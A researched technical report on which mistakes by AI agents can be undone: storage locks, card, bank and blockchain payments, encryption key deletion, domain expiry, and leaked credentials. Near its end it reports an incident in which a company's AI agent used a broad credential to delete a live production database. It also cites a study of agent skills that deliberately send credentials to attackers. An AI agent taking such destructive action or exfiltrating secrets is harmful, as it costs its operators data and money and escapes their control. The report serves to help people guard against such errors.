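S3 Object Lock protects individual versions of a file. If an agent tries to delete a locked version by its ID, the request fails with a "403 Access Denied" error. If the agent gives only the file's name, S3 returns a success response and adds a delete marker. The data is safe, but a program that needs the file will fail until somebody removes the marker or copies the old version back.

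The lock's mode determines whether anyone can lift it early. In governance mode, users with a special permission can remove it. This suits a company that wants to stop its agents from deleting backups but let a senior administrator correct a mistake. In compliance mode, not even the account's most powerful user can shorten the lock or delete the version before the date. The only way to delete the version early is to close the AWS account, so even this lock doesn't replace a copy kept outside the account.

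Google's Bucket Lock sets a minimum age that files in a bucket must reach before anyone can delete them. Once an administrator locks the policy, they can lengthen that period but never shorten or remove it. Soft delete then keeps deleted files recoverable for another seven days by default. With a locked 30-day period and this default, a file uploaded today stays recoverable for at least 37 days, as long as the project still exists.

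Turning on a strict lock is therefore irreversible. If an agent locks a backup for 10 years by mistake instead of 10 days, the company must pay to store it for the full 10 years or close the account. If the backup contains personal data that a customer has a legal right to have erased, the company may be unable to erase it. An agent that can create locks needs limits on their length, and trying a new policy in governance mode first is safer.

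A lock also preserves any damage already in the backup. If an agent corrupts a database on Monday and the company notices on Friday, the locked backups from Tuesday to Thursday all contain the damage. The lock has to last long enough that a backup from before Monday still exists on Friday. Locking the data also doesn't help if someone destroys its encryption key.

As a simpler safeguard against short windows, Snowflake lets an account's top administrators set a minimum Time Travel window. Snowflake applies the minimum or the table's own setting, whichever is longer. If the minimum is seven days and an agent sets a table's window to zero, the table can still be recovered for seven days. The administrators can easily correct a mistaken minimum later, but an agent with their role could also lower it.

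## Payments: cancellation, refunds and final settlement

A payment puts money in somebody else's account, so getting it back usually depends on the recipient, the recipient's bank or the rules of the payment system. By contrast, a customer who recovers data from a cloud provider rarely needs anyone else's consent. Someone who pays by card may have months to recover a mistaken payment, but after a wire or blockchain payment they may have to rely on the recipient's honesty or go to court.

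Much of the difference comes from settlement finality, the point after which neither the payer nor the payment system can revoke a payment. After that, the recipient can return the money only by making a new payment.

### The stages of a card payment

A card payment involves the bank that issued the customer's card, the shop's bank, and a card network, such as Visa, that connects the two banks. Most online shops also use a payment processor, such as Stripe.

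| Stage | What happens | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The issuer approves the payment and holds the money in the customer's account | The shop cancels the hold |
| Capture | The shop asks to collect the money | The shop issues a refund, which may still cancel the charge if it is quick |
| Clearing | The shop's bank sends the final details to the issuer through the network | Refund or chargeback |
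| Settlement | The banks pay each other, and the shop receives its money | Refund or chargeback |

Cancelling an authorization, often called voiding it, is the cleanest way to undo a card payment. No money moves at the authorization stage, according to *Card payment lifecycle*, a guide from Increase, which processes payments for card issuers. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* says that cancelling costs the shop nothing but is no longer possible once the payment has succeeded.

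If the shop does not capture the payment in time, the hold lapses and the customer keeps the money. The shop has seven days to capture most online card payments, according to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*. Visa allows slightly under five days when the shop starts the payment itself, as with a subscription. Mastercard, American Express and Discover allow two days for payments made in person.

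A customer can't cancel the hold that a card authorization places on their funds. According to Stripe's *Issuing disputes*, a guide for companies that issue cards through Stripe, the shop decides whether to reverse an authorization, and the cardholder can dispute the charge only after the shop captures the payment. An agent that orders the wrong item should therefore contact the shop at once, though it may already be too late to cancel because many shops authorize and capture in a single step.

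An agent also can't treat a missing hold as proof that it hasn't paid. Increase notes that a shop can sometimes charge a card without authorization, and can technically collect the money after a hold has expired. An agent that saw no hold and paid again could pay twice.

### Why a refund is a new payment

A refund issued very soon after the charge may work like a cancellation. Stripe calls this a reversal. The original charge disappears from the customer's statement, no separate credit appears, and Stripe keeps no fee. Stripe's *How disputes work* gives the usual limit as about two hours after capture.

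Any later refund is compensation, a separate payment in the opposite direction. Increase points out that Visa doesn't clearly link it to the original charge. The customer usually sees the money 5 to 10 business days later. Stripe doesn't return its processing fee to the shop or, according to its *Understanding fees for refunded payments*, any currency conversion fee.

The exchange rate may also change between a payment and its refund. In an example from Stripe's *Conversions on disputes and refunds*, a business that keeps its money in euros receives 60 dollars when a dollar is worth 0.88 euros, which comes to 52.80 euros before fees. By the time of the refund, the dollar has fallen to 0.86 euros, so the refund costs 51.60 euros and the business gains 1.20 euros. If the dollar had risen to 0.90 euros, the business would have lost 1.20 euros.

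With Stripe, the customer gets back exactly 60 dollars in either case. Adyen, another processor, lets businesses pass the difference on to the customer, who then receives a different amount than they paid. A customer whose card uses another currency may also have paid their bank a foreign exchange fee, according to Stripe's *Supported currencies*.

The shop also needs enough money in its available Stripe balance to pay the refund. If the balance is too low, a card refund stays pending until the shop adds money, and fails if that takes too long. Refunds to other payment methods fail immediately.

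A refund can also fail because the customer has closed the account it was sent to. The money may then take up to 30 days to return to the shop, which has to find another way to pay the customer. If the shop's agent tells the customer that the money has arrived as soon as Stripe accepts the request, it could be wrong for weeks.

A business may not be able to take back a mistaken refund. Stripe lets businesses cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only through its web dashboard, so an agent that works through the API can't correct the error itself. Even if an agent issues repeated refunds, Stripe won't refund more in total than the customer originally paid.

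### Chargebacks

If the shop refuses a refund, the cardholder can ask the card issuer to take the money back, which is called a chargeback. Stripe, a payment processor, immediately takes the disputed amount and a fee from the shop's balance, and the issuer then decides who keeps the money. Cardholders usually have 120 days to start a dispute, counted from the payment or, for something like a concert ticket, from the event. The shop has 7 to 21 days to respond, and the whole process can take two to three months.

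The deadline also depends on the reason for the dispute. For cards issued through Stripe, the cardholder has 110 days to dispute most processing errors on Visa, but only 80 days to dispute a duplicate charge on Mastercard. They can submit a dispute only once and can't add evidence afterward, so an agent that files before gathering its records may lose the only chance to recover the money.

Some mistakes by agents don't fit any permitted reason for a dispute. For Visa and Mastercard, fraud means the cardholder denies taking part in the transaction, which would be hard for a company to argue if it gave its agent the card. If the agent orders the wrong printer and the shop delivers exactly what the agent ordered, the company may have no grounds for a dispute. Consumer protection law may not help either, since most US rules on credit card disputes don't cover business cards, although the rules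 on unauthorized use do.

A double payment is easier to dispute because Visa has a category for it. Visa's *Duplicate Processing, Condition 12.6.1* requires the shop to accept the dispute unless it can show that the two charges were for different things, that it has already refunded one, or that the cardholder has dropped the claim. Stripe's *Dispute reason code categories* also lists a Visa code for "paid by other means", which could apply if an agent paid an invoice by card after paying it by bank transfer.

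An agent working for a shop cannot undo accepting a dispute, according to Stripe's *Respond to disputes*. It also risks losing a dispute if it ignores it because the customer has promised to withdraw it. The shop still has to submit evidence for the issuer to close the case in its favour.

### ACH transfers in the United States

Many wage and bill payments in the United States go through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that banks use to exchange payments in batches. An organization called Nacha writes the network's rules. The payer's bank can often remove a payment before sending the batch. After that, the payer may be able to send a reversal, an instruction to take the money back.

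Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* allows reversals for duplicate payments, wrong recipients and wrong amounts. It also allows them when money is collected earlier or sent later than intended, and in certain cases when an employee leaves a job. The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days after the original payment settled. A payer's change of mind or inability to fund the payment is not a valid reason for a reversal.

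The recipient doesn't have to agree to an ACH reversal, but the payer must try to notify them, according to Stockman Bank's *Reversals*. However, Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) explains that the recipient's bank doesn't have to process the reversal and may return it if the account holds too little money. This is because the network treats a reversal as another transfer, according to Increase's *ACH Reversals*.

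The Clearing House (2021), a payment network operator, discussed in a newsletter the case of a company that had paid someone twice. The recipient's bank returned the reversal for lack of funds. The rules let the company try again, but only within the same five banking days.

Guidance differs on how quickly to reverse a mistaken payment. Increase and Stockman Bank tell payers to send a reversal within 24 hours of noticing the error. MACHA, a payments association, applies that limit only to reversals of whole files of payments. An agent that finds a duplicate payment can meet the limit, whether or not it applies, by having the reversal sent the same day.

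If a reversal isn't possible, the payer's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money. Since October 2024, it has been able to ask for any reason, according to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*. The recipient's bank can refuse, but since April 2025 it has had to report its decision or the status of the request within 10 banking days. The payer's bank must cover losses the recipient's bank suffers by complying, so it may be reluctant to ask.

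### Wires and instant payments

Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large and urgent transfers, settles each payment individually, and a payment becomes final when the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank. The payer's bank can still ask for the money back, but the receiving bank has to agree and will often want its customer's consent. If the recipient refuses, the payer may have to sue. Courts often order people to return money they received by mistake, but a lawsuit costs money and the recipient may have already spent the payment.

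Instant payments reach final settlement within seconds, at any hour. A Federal Register (2020) notice from the Federal Reserve defines an instant payment as one that the banks settle and the recipient receives almost immediately. The Federal Reserve launched its instant system, FedNow, in 2023, and the law firm McGlinchey describes FedNow payments as irrevocable.

Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), a bank should send any request for the return of a payment within 60 days of settlement, though requests that report fraud have no such limit. The receiving bank can return all or part of the money, refuse or investigate. The procedures recommend that it answer by the end of the next business day, or within 10 business days if it needs to investigate.

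A bank that receives a FedNow payment can accept it without immediately giving the money to its customer. If the bank then rejects the payment, it has to send the money back. This delay could stop a suspicious payment, but the receiving bank decides when to use it, so a payer can't rely on it to catch a mistake.

RTP, The Clearing House's instant system in the United States, and SEPA Instant, the European system for payments in euros, work in much the same way. The payer's bank can request the money back but can't take it. Some countries have rules for compensating people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, but these generally don't help an agent that has paid a genuine supplier twice.

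### Blockchain transfers

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain, with no central operator to reverse a payment. On Bitcoin, the network adds a transaction to a block of transactions on average about 10 minutes after the sender broadcasts it, if the fee is high enough. Until then, some wallets let the sender replace the transaction with one that pays a higher fee and returns the money, but the original may still get into a block first.

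Each further block, or confirmation, makes the payment harder to reverse, because an attacker would have to rebuild the block containing the payment and all later ones faster than the rest of the network adds new ones. Recipients of large Bitcoin payments often wait for six confirmations, which take about an hour. After that, the sender can get the money back only if the recipient returns it, which is impossible if the agent sent it to an address that nobody controls.

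Stablecoins, tokens that aim to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, are a partial exception. The issuers of the two largest, USDT and USDC, can freeze tokens at an address, which stops the recipient from spending them but doesn't return them to the payer. Some issuers can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to somebody else. Issuers mostly use these powers for thefts, sanctions and court orders, so a company that has paid an invoice twice shouldn't expect their help.

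### A 5,000-dollar invoice paid twice

Suppose an agent pays a supplier's $5,000 invoice but loses its connection before receiving confirmation. It assumes the payment failed and sends it again, and both payments go through.

| Method | Last moment to cancel the second payment | Next remedy | Who must agree | What the mistake may cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Before the supplier captures it | Refund, then chargeback | The supplier for a refund, the card issuer for a chargeback | The supplier's processing fee, or 5,000 dollars if both remedies fail |
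| ACH transfer | Before the payer's bank sends the batch | Reversal within five banking days, then a return request | The supplier's bank | Up to 5,000 dollars |
| Fedwire | Before the payer's bank sends the wire | Return request | The supplier's bank, and often the supplier | Up to 5,000 dollars and the wire fee |
| FedNow, RTP or SEPA Instant | Before the payer's bank sends it, often within seconds | Return request | The supplier's bank, and often the supplier | Up to 5,000 dollars, or the same value in euros |
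| Blockchain | Before the first confirmation, if the wallet allows it | Asking the supplier to return the money | The supplier | Up to 5,000 dollars and the network fees |

If the supplier is honest, the mistake can be fixed with any of these methods. The supplier could also keep the second 5,000 dollars as credit toward the next invoice, which avoids refund fees but leaves the payer short of cash until then. If the supplier refunds a card payment on which its processor charged 3%, it would lose 150 dollars because of a mistake it didn't make, and it might reasonably ask the payer to cover that.

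The payment method matters more when the supplier is uncooperative or bankrupt. A card payer may still recover the money, because the supplier's bank or processor usually has to cover a chargeback the supplier can't pay. An ACH reversal can't recover money from an empty account.

How soon somebody notices the mistake also matters. If both ACH transfers settle on a Monday, the reversal has to reach the supplier's bank by the following Monday, assuming no holidays. A company that checks its accounts once a month could easily miss this deadline, but it would still have time to dispute a duplicate card payment.

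The payer should also avoid recovering the money twice. If the agent requests a reversal and also e-mails the supplier for a refund, both may succeed, and the payer then owes the supplier 5,000 dollars. Stripe warns of a similar problem when a business refunds a bank debit while the customer's bank is also disputing it. The agent should find out whether one remedy has worked before trying another.

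### Delaying and limiting payments

A shop can keep a card payment cancellable for longer by delaying capture. Stripe lets shops authorize a payment when the customer orders and capture it manually later. It is also testing automatic capture after a delay, such as three days. If an agent orders 50 chairs instead of 5, the shop can cancel the hold before capture instead of refunding the payment. Some payment methods, including ACH debits, don't support separate authorization and capture.

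WooCommerce, a widely used online shop program, has a setting for manual capture, but its *Authorize and Capture Guide* warns that the program captures payment for agents' orders immediately unless the shop has also enabled manual capture in Stripe's dashboard. A shop owner who has changed only the WooCommerce setting might wrongly believe there is still time to cancel an agent's order.

The payer can't control when a shop captures a payment, but can schedule a bank transfer for later. If an agent schedules an invoice payment for 5 pm the next day, a person has until then to notice a mistake and cancel the payment, though the bank may stop accepting cancellations earlier. The delay is especially useful for wires and instant payments, which allow almost no time for cancellation once sent. Scheduling too far ahead could make the payment late.

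Spending limits cap the damage, but a limit of 6,000 dollars per payment would still allow both 5,000-dollar payments. A limit of 6,000 dollars per month for that supplier would block the second. Requiring a second person's approval can also help, provided that person can see what the agent has already paid, since the second request would otherwise look as reasonable as the first.

### Idempotency keys

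An idempotency key stops a repeated request from making a second payment. The agent's software creates a unique key for each payment and sends it with the request. The processor stores the key with the result. If the connection fails and the software resends the request with the same key, the processor returns the stored result instead of charging the card again. Gray's numbered cash withdrawals were an early use of the same idea.

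This would have prevented the double payment in the example, but only if the agent reused the key. An agent gets no protection if it creates a new key for each attempt, loses the key in a crash, or returns to a checkpoint saved before the payment. Before sending the first request, the software should therefore store the key somewhere that survives a restart.

One solution is to derive the key from the supplier's name and the invoice number, so that any agent working on the invoice produces the same key. If the company pays in instalments, the key must also include the instalment number, or the processor will treat the second instalment as a repeat of the first.

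Processors may delete idempotency keys after a day or so, and a key sent to one processor has no effect at another. If an agent tries to pay by card, gets no answer and switches to a bank transfer, the key can't prevent a double payment. The agent needs to find out what happened to the card payment before sending the transfer. A key also won't help if the supplier sends the same bill twice under different invoice numbers.

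### Payment protocols for agents

Disputes often depend on what the customer approved, which can be hard to establish when an agent made the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced on 16 September 2025, is designed to record that approval, according to *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. Version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two linked records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, the Payment Mandate covers the payment, and each has a matching receipt.

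The payments company Eco describes how this works when the user is present. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a separate, non-AI interface, which shows the user the details and collects a digital signature. The provider of the user's payment details checks the signed Payment Mandate and gives the agent a credential to pay with. The shop then checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the order it created, and starts the payment. A user who won't be present can sign limits beforehand, such as a maximum price.

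If a company signed for one 5,000-dollar payment and the supplier received two, these records would support a claim that the second was a duplicate. They would be less helpful if the agent had asked for approval again and a busy employee had signed, because the supplier could then show that the company approved both payments.

AP2 doesn't provide a way to get money back. Its stated purpose is to give payment networks evidence for deciding who is liable, which leaves refunds and chargebacks to the existing rules. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026) proposes adding delivery checks, time limits, a process for passing on disputes, and instructions for holding money in escrow, where a third party keeps it until the seller has delivered. A buyer could then recover the money more easily if nothing arrived, because the seller wouldn't have it yet. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which is a working document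 and not an approved standard, and it expires in March 2027.

Some purchases by agents won't have these records, because the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for shopping through agents uses AP2 mandates only when both the shop and the agent's platform support them.

OpenAI and Stripe published another standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. It lets an agent's platform give a shop a payment token that works only at that shop, up to a set amount and until a set time. The shop remains the seller, so customers request refunds from it, and card disputes follow the usual rules. A token with a total limit of 5,000 dollars would stop the supplier from charging twice for the same invoice, unless the agent obtained a second token when it retried the payment.

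## Destroyed keys, released names and disclosed information

Some losses leave the data intact, so restoring it from a backup doesn't help. A company that destroys the only key to its encrypted files still has the files but can't read them. If it gives up its domain name, its website is still on the server, but someone else can register the name and receive its visitors. If it publishes a password, strangers have the password too.

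### Why destroying a key destroys every copy

Encryption turns data into ciphertext, which nobody can read without the right key. Ten backups encrypted with one key all depend on that key, even if they are stored in different regions or with different providers and a retention lock protects them.

Cloud customers often keep their keys in a key management service, which encrypts and decrypts data on request and normally doesn't release the keys. AWS and Google Cloud both call theirs KMS, and Microsoft's is Azure Key Vault.

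Deleting a key may not have visible effects right away. Many cloud services encrypt each disk or file with its own "data key" and use the main key only to encrypt the data keys. A running server may hold a decrypted data key in memory and keep working until it restarts. AWS warns that scheduling a main key for deletion might not immediately affect the data keys it protects. If an agent schedules a deletion and then finds that the website still loads, the key may still be needed.

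### Disabling a key before deleting it

A disabled key can't encrypt or decrypt anything, but the service keeps it, and an administrator can turn it back on. Deleting a key destroys it after a waiting period. Requests to use the key fail in both cases, so disabling it is a good way to find out what deletion would break.

Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* recommends disabling a key first and watching the logs for programs that try to use it. If a program needs the key only once a quarter, the owner should leave the key disabled until that program has run successfully without it.

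The waiting period alone may be too short to reveal that a key is still needed. Suppose an agent schedules a key for deletion on 1 February, with a 30-day wait, and the finance department next needs it for a report on 1 April. AWS would delete the key in early March. AWS lets customers set an alarm for attempts to use a key that is awaiting deletion, but the alarm would not go off here because nobody would try to use the key during the wait.

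AWS doesn't record how much data a key has encrypted, so the owner has to work out the key's past use from logs. Google Cloud offers usage tracking but warns that even its full set of checks can't guarantee that nobody needs the key.

Old key versions can also look unused after rotation, which creates a new version of a key for future use. Google Cloud encrypts new data with the version marked as primary, but older data still needs the version that encrypted it. An agent that tidied up by destroying every version except the newest would make the older data unreadable.

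### How long each service waits

| Service | Default waiting period | Possible range | Can anyone end it early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | No, but a user can cancel the deletion and schedule a shorter wait |
| Google Cloud KMS | 30 days | 24 hours to 120 days for most keys | No |
| Azure Key Vault | 90 days | 7 to 90 days | Yes, unless purge protection is on |

On AWS, whoever schedules a key's deletion chooses the waiting period, so an agent that picks the minimum leaves the owner a week to notice. The deletion may happen up to 24 hours later than scheduled. Customers can delete only the keys they manage themselves.

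Google Cloud sets the waiting period before destroying a key when a customer creates the key, and nobody can change it afterward. An organization can enforce a minimum period for all its keys. Comments in some of Google's sample code still give the recovery period as 24 hours, so an agent that relied on them could give up on a key that it could still restore for almost a month.

A key recovered by cancelling its deletion is disabled, according to AWS's *Cancel key deletion* and Google Cloud's *Key version states*, so someone has to enable it before programs can use it again.

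Azure Key Vault stores keys, passwords and certificates in containers called vaults. New vaults have soft delete, which nobody can turn off. The customer must choose the recovery period when creating the vault. Deleting something permanently takes a delete and then a purge, which needs its own permission. Microsoft says purge protection is off by default, although many Azure services that use these keys require it. Without it, anyone with the purge permission can end a 90-day recovery period immediately.

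An agent could easily destroy keys while trying to fix an error. Suppose it deletes an Azure vault and tries to create a new one with the same name. Azure rejects the request because the name is still reserved for the deleted vault. The agent could purge the old vault to free the name, but this would destroy every key inside it. If purge protection is on, the purge would fail. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* states that nobody, including Microsoft, can override this protection.

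Deleting a vault also removes its role assignments, which control who may use it. Recovering the vault in time doesn't restore them, so they may need to be recreated.

### When a spare copy of a key helps

Some customers create a key elsewhere, import it into the cloud service and keep the original. This protects them from a mistaken deletion with some providers but not others. On Google Cloud, a customer can restore a destroyed key by importing the same key material again.

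On AWS, a customer can delete imported key material and later import it again into the same KMS key. But if the customer deletes a symmetric KMS key, which both encrypts and decrypts data, a new KMS key made from identical material can't decrypt the existing ciphertexts, because AWS ties each one to information unique to the original key.

In an asymmetric key pair, the public key encrypts messages and the private key decrypts them. If the owner imported the pair and kept a copy, they can recreate the key on AWS. If they have no copy, the deletion can keep causing losses, because people who downloaded the public key can still encrypt messages with it. They get no warning that nobody can decrypt those messages, and AWS's alarms don't detect that they are still using the key.

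### Cryptographic erasure

An organization can also destroy a key to make data unreadable, which is called cryptographic erasure. The current US guidance is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in September 2025 to replace its 2014 edition.

NIST explained in its July 2025 public draft that cryptographic erasure usually takes a fraction of a second, however large the disk. It may also be the only workable method for cloud storage, because customers can't reach the physical disks to wipe or shred them.

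The draft advises against relying on this method if sensitive data was on the device before encryption began, since unencrypted traces may remain. The organization must also destroy every copy of the key, including backups and copies left with a third party. According to NIST (2025), the final version gives more guidance on destroying keys and clarifies when an organization may be able to use the method with keys managed outside the device.

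A spare key therefore helps someone who deleted a key by mistake, but it also keeps data recoverable when someone meant to erase it. AWS gives the example of CloudHSM, its service that keeps keys on dedicated hardware. AWS doesn't remove deleted keys from backups of that hardware, so a customer who wants to erase data for good has to find and delete those backups too.

The waiting periods also delay cryptographic erasure in the cloud. On AWS, a customer has to wait at least a week for the key to be deleted. Google Cloud may keep the key material for up to 45 days after the scheduled destruction time, although the customer can't recover it then. Erasure also doesn't affect data that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere.

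### Domain names

A domain name, such as example.com, directs browsers and e-mail to the right servers. The owner rents it through a company called a registrar, and a registry keeps the central record of every name with the same ending. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, sets rules for most general-purpose endings, such as .com and .org.

ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires these registries to offer a 30-day redemption period after a registrar deletes a name. During this period, the name doesn't work, and the former owner can ask the registrar to restore it. ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* says the registry removes the name from its database five days after redemption ends, and other people can then register it. DNSimple's *Domain Expiration Reference*, a registrar's guide, says nobody can recover the name during those five days.

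In one of ICANN's examples, a registration expires on 1 October and the registrar deletes it on 20 October. Adding the recovery periods gives this timetable:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 1 September and 24 September | The registrar sends reminders |
| 1 October | The registration expires, but the owner can still renew it |
| By 6 October | The registrar sends another reminder |
| By 12 October | The registrar stops the name from leading to the owner's website |
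| 20 October | The registrar deletes the name, and redemption begins |
| 19 November | Redemption ends |
| 24 November | The registry releases the name |

The owner in this example had 19 days after expiry to renew, but ICANN allows registrars to delete a name at any time after it expires. Restoring a deleted name also costs more than renewing it. DNSimple charges a restore fee on top of the renewal fee and takes up to a day to restore the name.

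Mail to an address at an expired domain may stop arriving, so the owner may miss the last reminder if the registrar sends it there. ICANN recommends giving the registrar a second address that doesn't depend on the domain. If an agent manages the company's mail, a person should also receive the reminders in case the agent files them as advertising.

If an agent deletes a working domain by mistake, the redemption period starts immediately and the website goes down. An agent that registers a new name and deletes it within the first few days may get no redemption period, because ICANN exempts deletions made during the initial grace period. Some domain endings, including .uk, follow other rules. Owners can ask the registrar to set a status called `clientDeleteProhibited`, which makes the registry reject deletion requests until the registrar removes it.

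Once a stranger has registered a domain name that a company released, restoring a backup doesn't help much. The company can put its website up at a new address, but old links and bookmarks lead to the stranger's server. The stranger can also receive e-mail sent to the company's old addresses. If employees used those addresses to sign up for other services, the stranger may be able to request password resets and take over the accounts. To get the name back, the company may have to buy it or make a legal claim to it.

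### Account names, storage buckets and network addresses

Many online services let a new user claim the name of a deleted or renamed account, sometimes after a delay. Links to the old account may then lead to the new user's page. Software that downloads code from an address containing the old name could receive the new user's code instead.

Storage buckets carry a similar risk when all of a provider's customers share one set of names. Suppose an agent copies a company's files out of a bucket called `example-downloads`, checks the copies and deletes the bucket. The company loses no data, but if its installer still fetches updates from the old name, a stranger could create a bucket with that name and supply malicious updates. The agent could have prevented this by emptying the bucket and keeping it, which would have cost almost nothing.

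When a cloud customer releases a server's public IP address, the number other computers use to reach it, the provider can assign that address to another customer. If the first customer's domain records still point there, visitors to `shop.example.com` may reach the new customer's server under the first customer's domain name. The first customer can sometimes recover the address if nobody else has taken it, but recovery isn't guaranteed.

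An agent should remove or change every reference to a name or address before releasing it. It can search the company's own code and domain records, but it can't find every link in other people's programs and documents. If outsiders use the name, keeping it is usually less trouble than dealing with a takeover.

Azure temporarily reduces the risk that a stranger will take a deleted vault's name. Vault names are unique across all customers, and nobody can use the name during the vault's recovery period. This also stops an agent from reusing the name.

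### Undo send, message recall and deleted posts

"Undo send" in an e-mail program cancels a message that the program hasn't sent yet. The program waits before sending each message to give the user time to cancel. Gmail, for example, lets users choose a delay of up to 30 seconds. This also follows Gray's advice to postpone an action that can't be undone.

An agent that sends mail through an API may not get this delay, so its developer may have to add one. The agent could hold each message for ten minutes so a person can read it and cancel it if necessary. This would suit a newsletter, but not a login code that expires after five minutes.

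Message recall can remove a delivered message only if the recipient's mail system carries out the request. In Microsoft Outlook, recall is meant for messages within one organization and can't retrieve a message from an outside customer's mailbox. Even a successful recall doesn't remove screenshots or copies that a colleague forwarded elsewhere. A recall notice may also draw attention to a message that the recipient would otherwise have ignored.

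Deleting a public post is often worthwhile because the site stops showing it to new readers. But people may have saved it, search engines and archives may have copied it, and the site may have e-mailed the full text to followers. The owner controls only some of the copies, as with deleted commits on GitHub and packages on mirrors. An agent can truthfully report that it deleted the post, but not that nobody can still read it.

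### A leaked credential

If an agent publishes a credential, such as a password or an access key, nobody can make the people who saw it forget it. But the owner can revoke it by telling the service to stop accepting it, and it then gives no access even if it stays public. Other sensitive information, such as a medical diagnosis, can't be revoked.

Removing a credential from a file doesn't revoke it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. After the researchers disclosed their findings, 107 repositories removed credentials written into their code, but the credentials remained in more than 50 independent forks.

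The study also found that credentials can leak in a way specific to agents. In 75.8% of cases, a skill printed the credential in its output or logs, and the agent's software passed that text to the language model. A programmer who prints a password while testing may see it only on their own screen. An agent that runs the same code may send the password to the model's provider and save it in a conversation log that colleagues can read, so a credential can need replacing even if it never appeared on a public page. In 13.1% of cases, the skill deliberately sent credentials to an attacker.

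### How quickly strangers try leaked keys

*Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) reports a test by the software vendor Codatus of how quickly someone uses a key after a private repository becomes public. Codatus put a working AWS key in each of 75 throwaway repositories, made each repository public for a set time, and logged every use of the keys. It tested five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories for each. It concluded that a newly public repository goes unnoticed for about six minutes.

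That conclusion is too reassuring, because the test detected only attempts to use a key. A program could have downloaded the repository in the first minute and tried the key later, or never. A writer at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats, raised this possibility after a similar experiment in which some keys attracted no attempts for days. If an agent makes a repository public for even two minutes, the owner should revoke any credentials in it.

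Another test, by Cybenari, found faster use in some places. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* lists how soon somebody first tried the AWS key left in each location:

| Where the key was | Time to first use |
|---|---|
| npm | Under 60 seconds |
| PyPI | 119 seconds |
| GitHub | 127 seconds |
| Pastebin, a site for sharing text | 50 minutes |
| A web server | 47 hours |
| Docker Hub, a store for packaged software | 6.9 days |

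prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, which appears to describe the same test, explains that the researcher made one key for each location. The table therefore shows what happened to single keys, and another key on Docker Hub might have lasted an hour or a month. But it does show that strangers can find a key on npm or GitHub before a person has had time to read an alert.

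The people who try a leaked key aren't always thieves, because security companies and researchers also look for leaked keys, sometimes to warn their owners. The SANS writer received alerts within minutes of posting AWS keys on GitHub, and almost all the attempts came from one company. The owner usually can't tell who copied the key for later use, so it isn't safe to keep even if the first person to try it was harmless.

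Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test in which the company leaked AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Automated programs checked what each key allowed and tried to run AI models with it, which could have left the keys' owner with the bill. Entro sells protection for such credentials, so it has an interest in showing that the threat is serious.

### Revoking a credential without breaking everything

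The SANS writer advises creating new AWS keys and deactivating the leaked ones. Deactivating the old key first stops the programs that use it until they receive the new one, but updating every program first gives a stranger more time to use the old key. If the key is already public and can delete data, deactivating it first is usually better, despite the short outage.

Where a service allows it, deactivating an access key before deleting it makes a mistake reversible, as disabling an encryption key does. If an agent confuses two similar keys and deactivates the wrong one, someone can reactivate it. If the agent deletes the wrong one, the owner can normally create another, but has to install it everywhere the old one was used.

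The agent must also check what else it exposed. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of credentials on public web pages, describes a public JavaScript file that contained exposed credentials. When researchers examined the file, they found more credentials, private encryption keys and the addresses of internal services. Revoking only the credential that triggered the alert would have left the others working.

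If a stranger has a leaked encryption key and a copy of the files encrypted with it, encrypting the owner's files again with a new key won't protect the stranger's copy. One reason to keep keys in a management service is that a stranger may then get only a password that lets them ask the service to decrypt files, and the owner can stop further decryption by revoking that password.

### What revocation leaves unrepaired

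Revoking a credential prevents further use but doesn't undo what someone has already done with it, which can be a lot if the credential gives broad access. *Keys on Doormats* found 119 GitHub credentials that together gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. Individual credentials gave access to anywhere from zero to 3,496 repositories. Another credential gave administrator access to all the code that set up a company's computer systems, and to its payment services.

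Of these credentials, 20 allowed the holder to change the automated systems that test and release software, 20 to publish packages, nine to delete repositories, and 13 to administer whole organizations. The study counted what the credentials permitted, so these figures don't show that anyone had used them in these ways.

A stranger who had one of these credentials for an hour before its owner revoked it may have downloaded private code, and the owner can't take those copies back. If the code contained other passwords, the owner has to revoke them too. A repository the stranger deleted may still be within GitHub's 90-day recovery period. If the stranger published a malicious package, the owner needs to issue a warning and a corrected release, and people who installed the package may need to clean their own machines.

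The stranger may also have prepared a way back in. With an administrator's credential, they could invite another account, create a second key or change an automated process to send them the new passwords. Some systems issue temporary credentials that keep working for a while after the original is revoked. The owner should check for all of these soon after revoking the leaked credential.

To find out how the credential was used, the owner needs the service's logs from the moment of exposure until the revocation took effect. Starting from the first alert could miss earlier use. The logs may be incomplete, since a service might record changes to files but not every download. If the service doesn't record downloads, the owner should assume that someone may have copied everything the credential could read.

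## Cases in which AI agents deleted data

A company's own AI agent can do as much damage with a broad-access credential as a stranger could. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, an agent used such a credential to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental businesses. The company got its data back about two days later, from a copy that its founder couldn't see and that nobody had promised him.

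### One request to Railway

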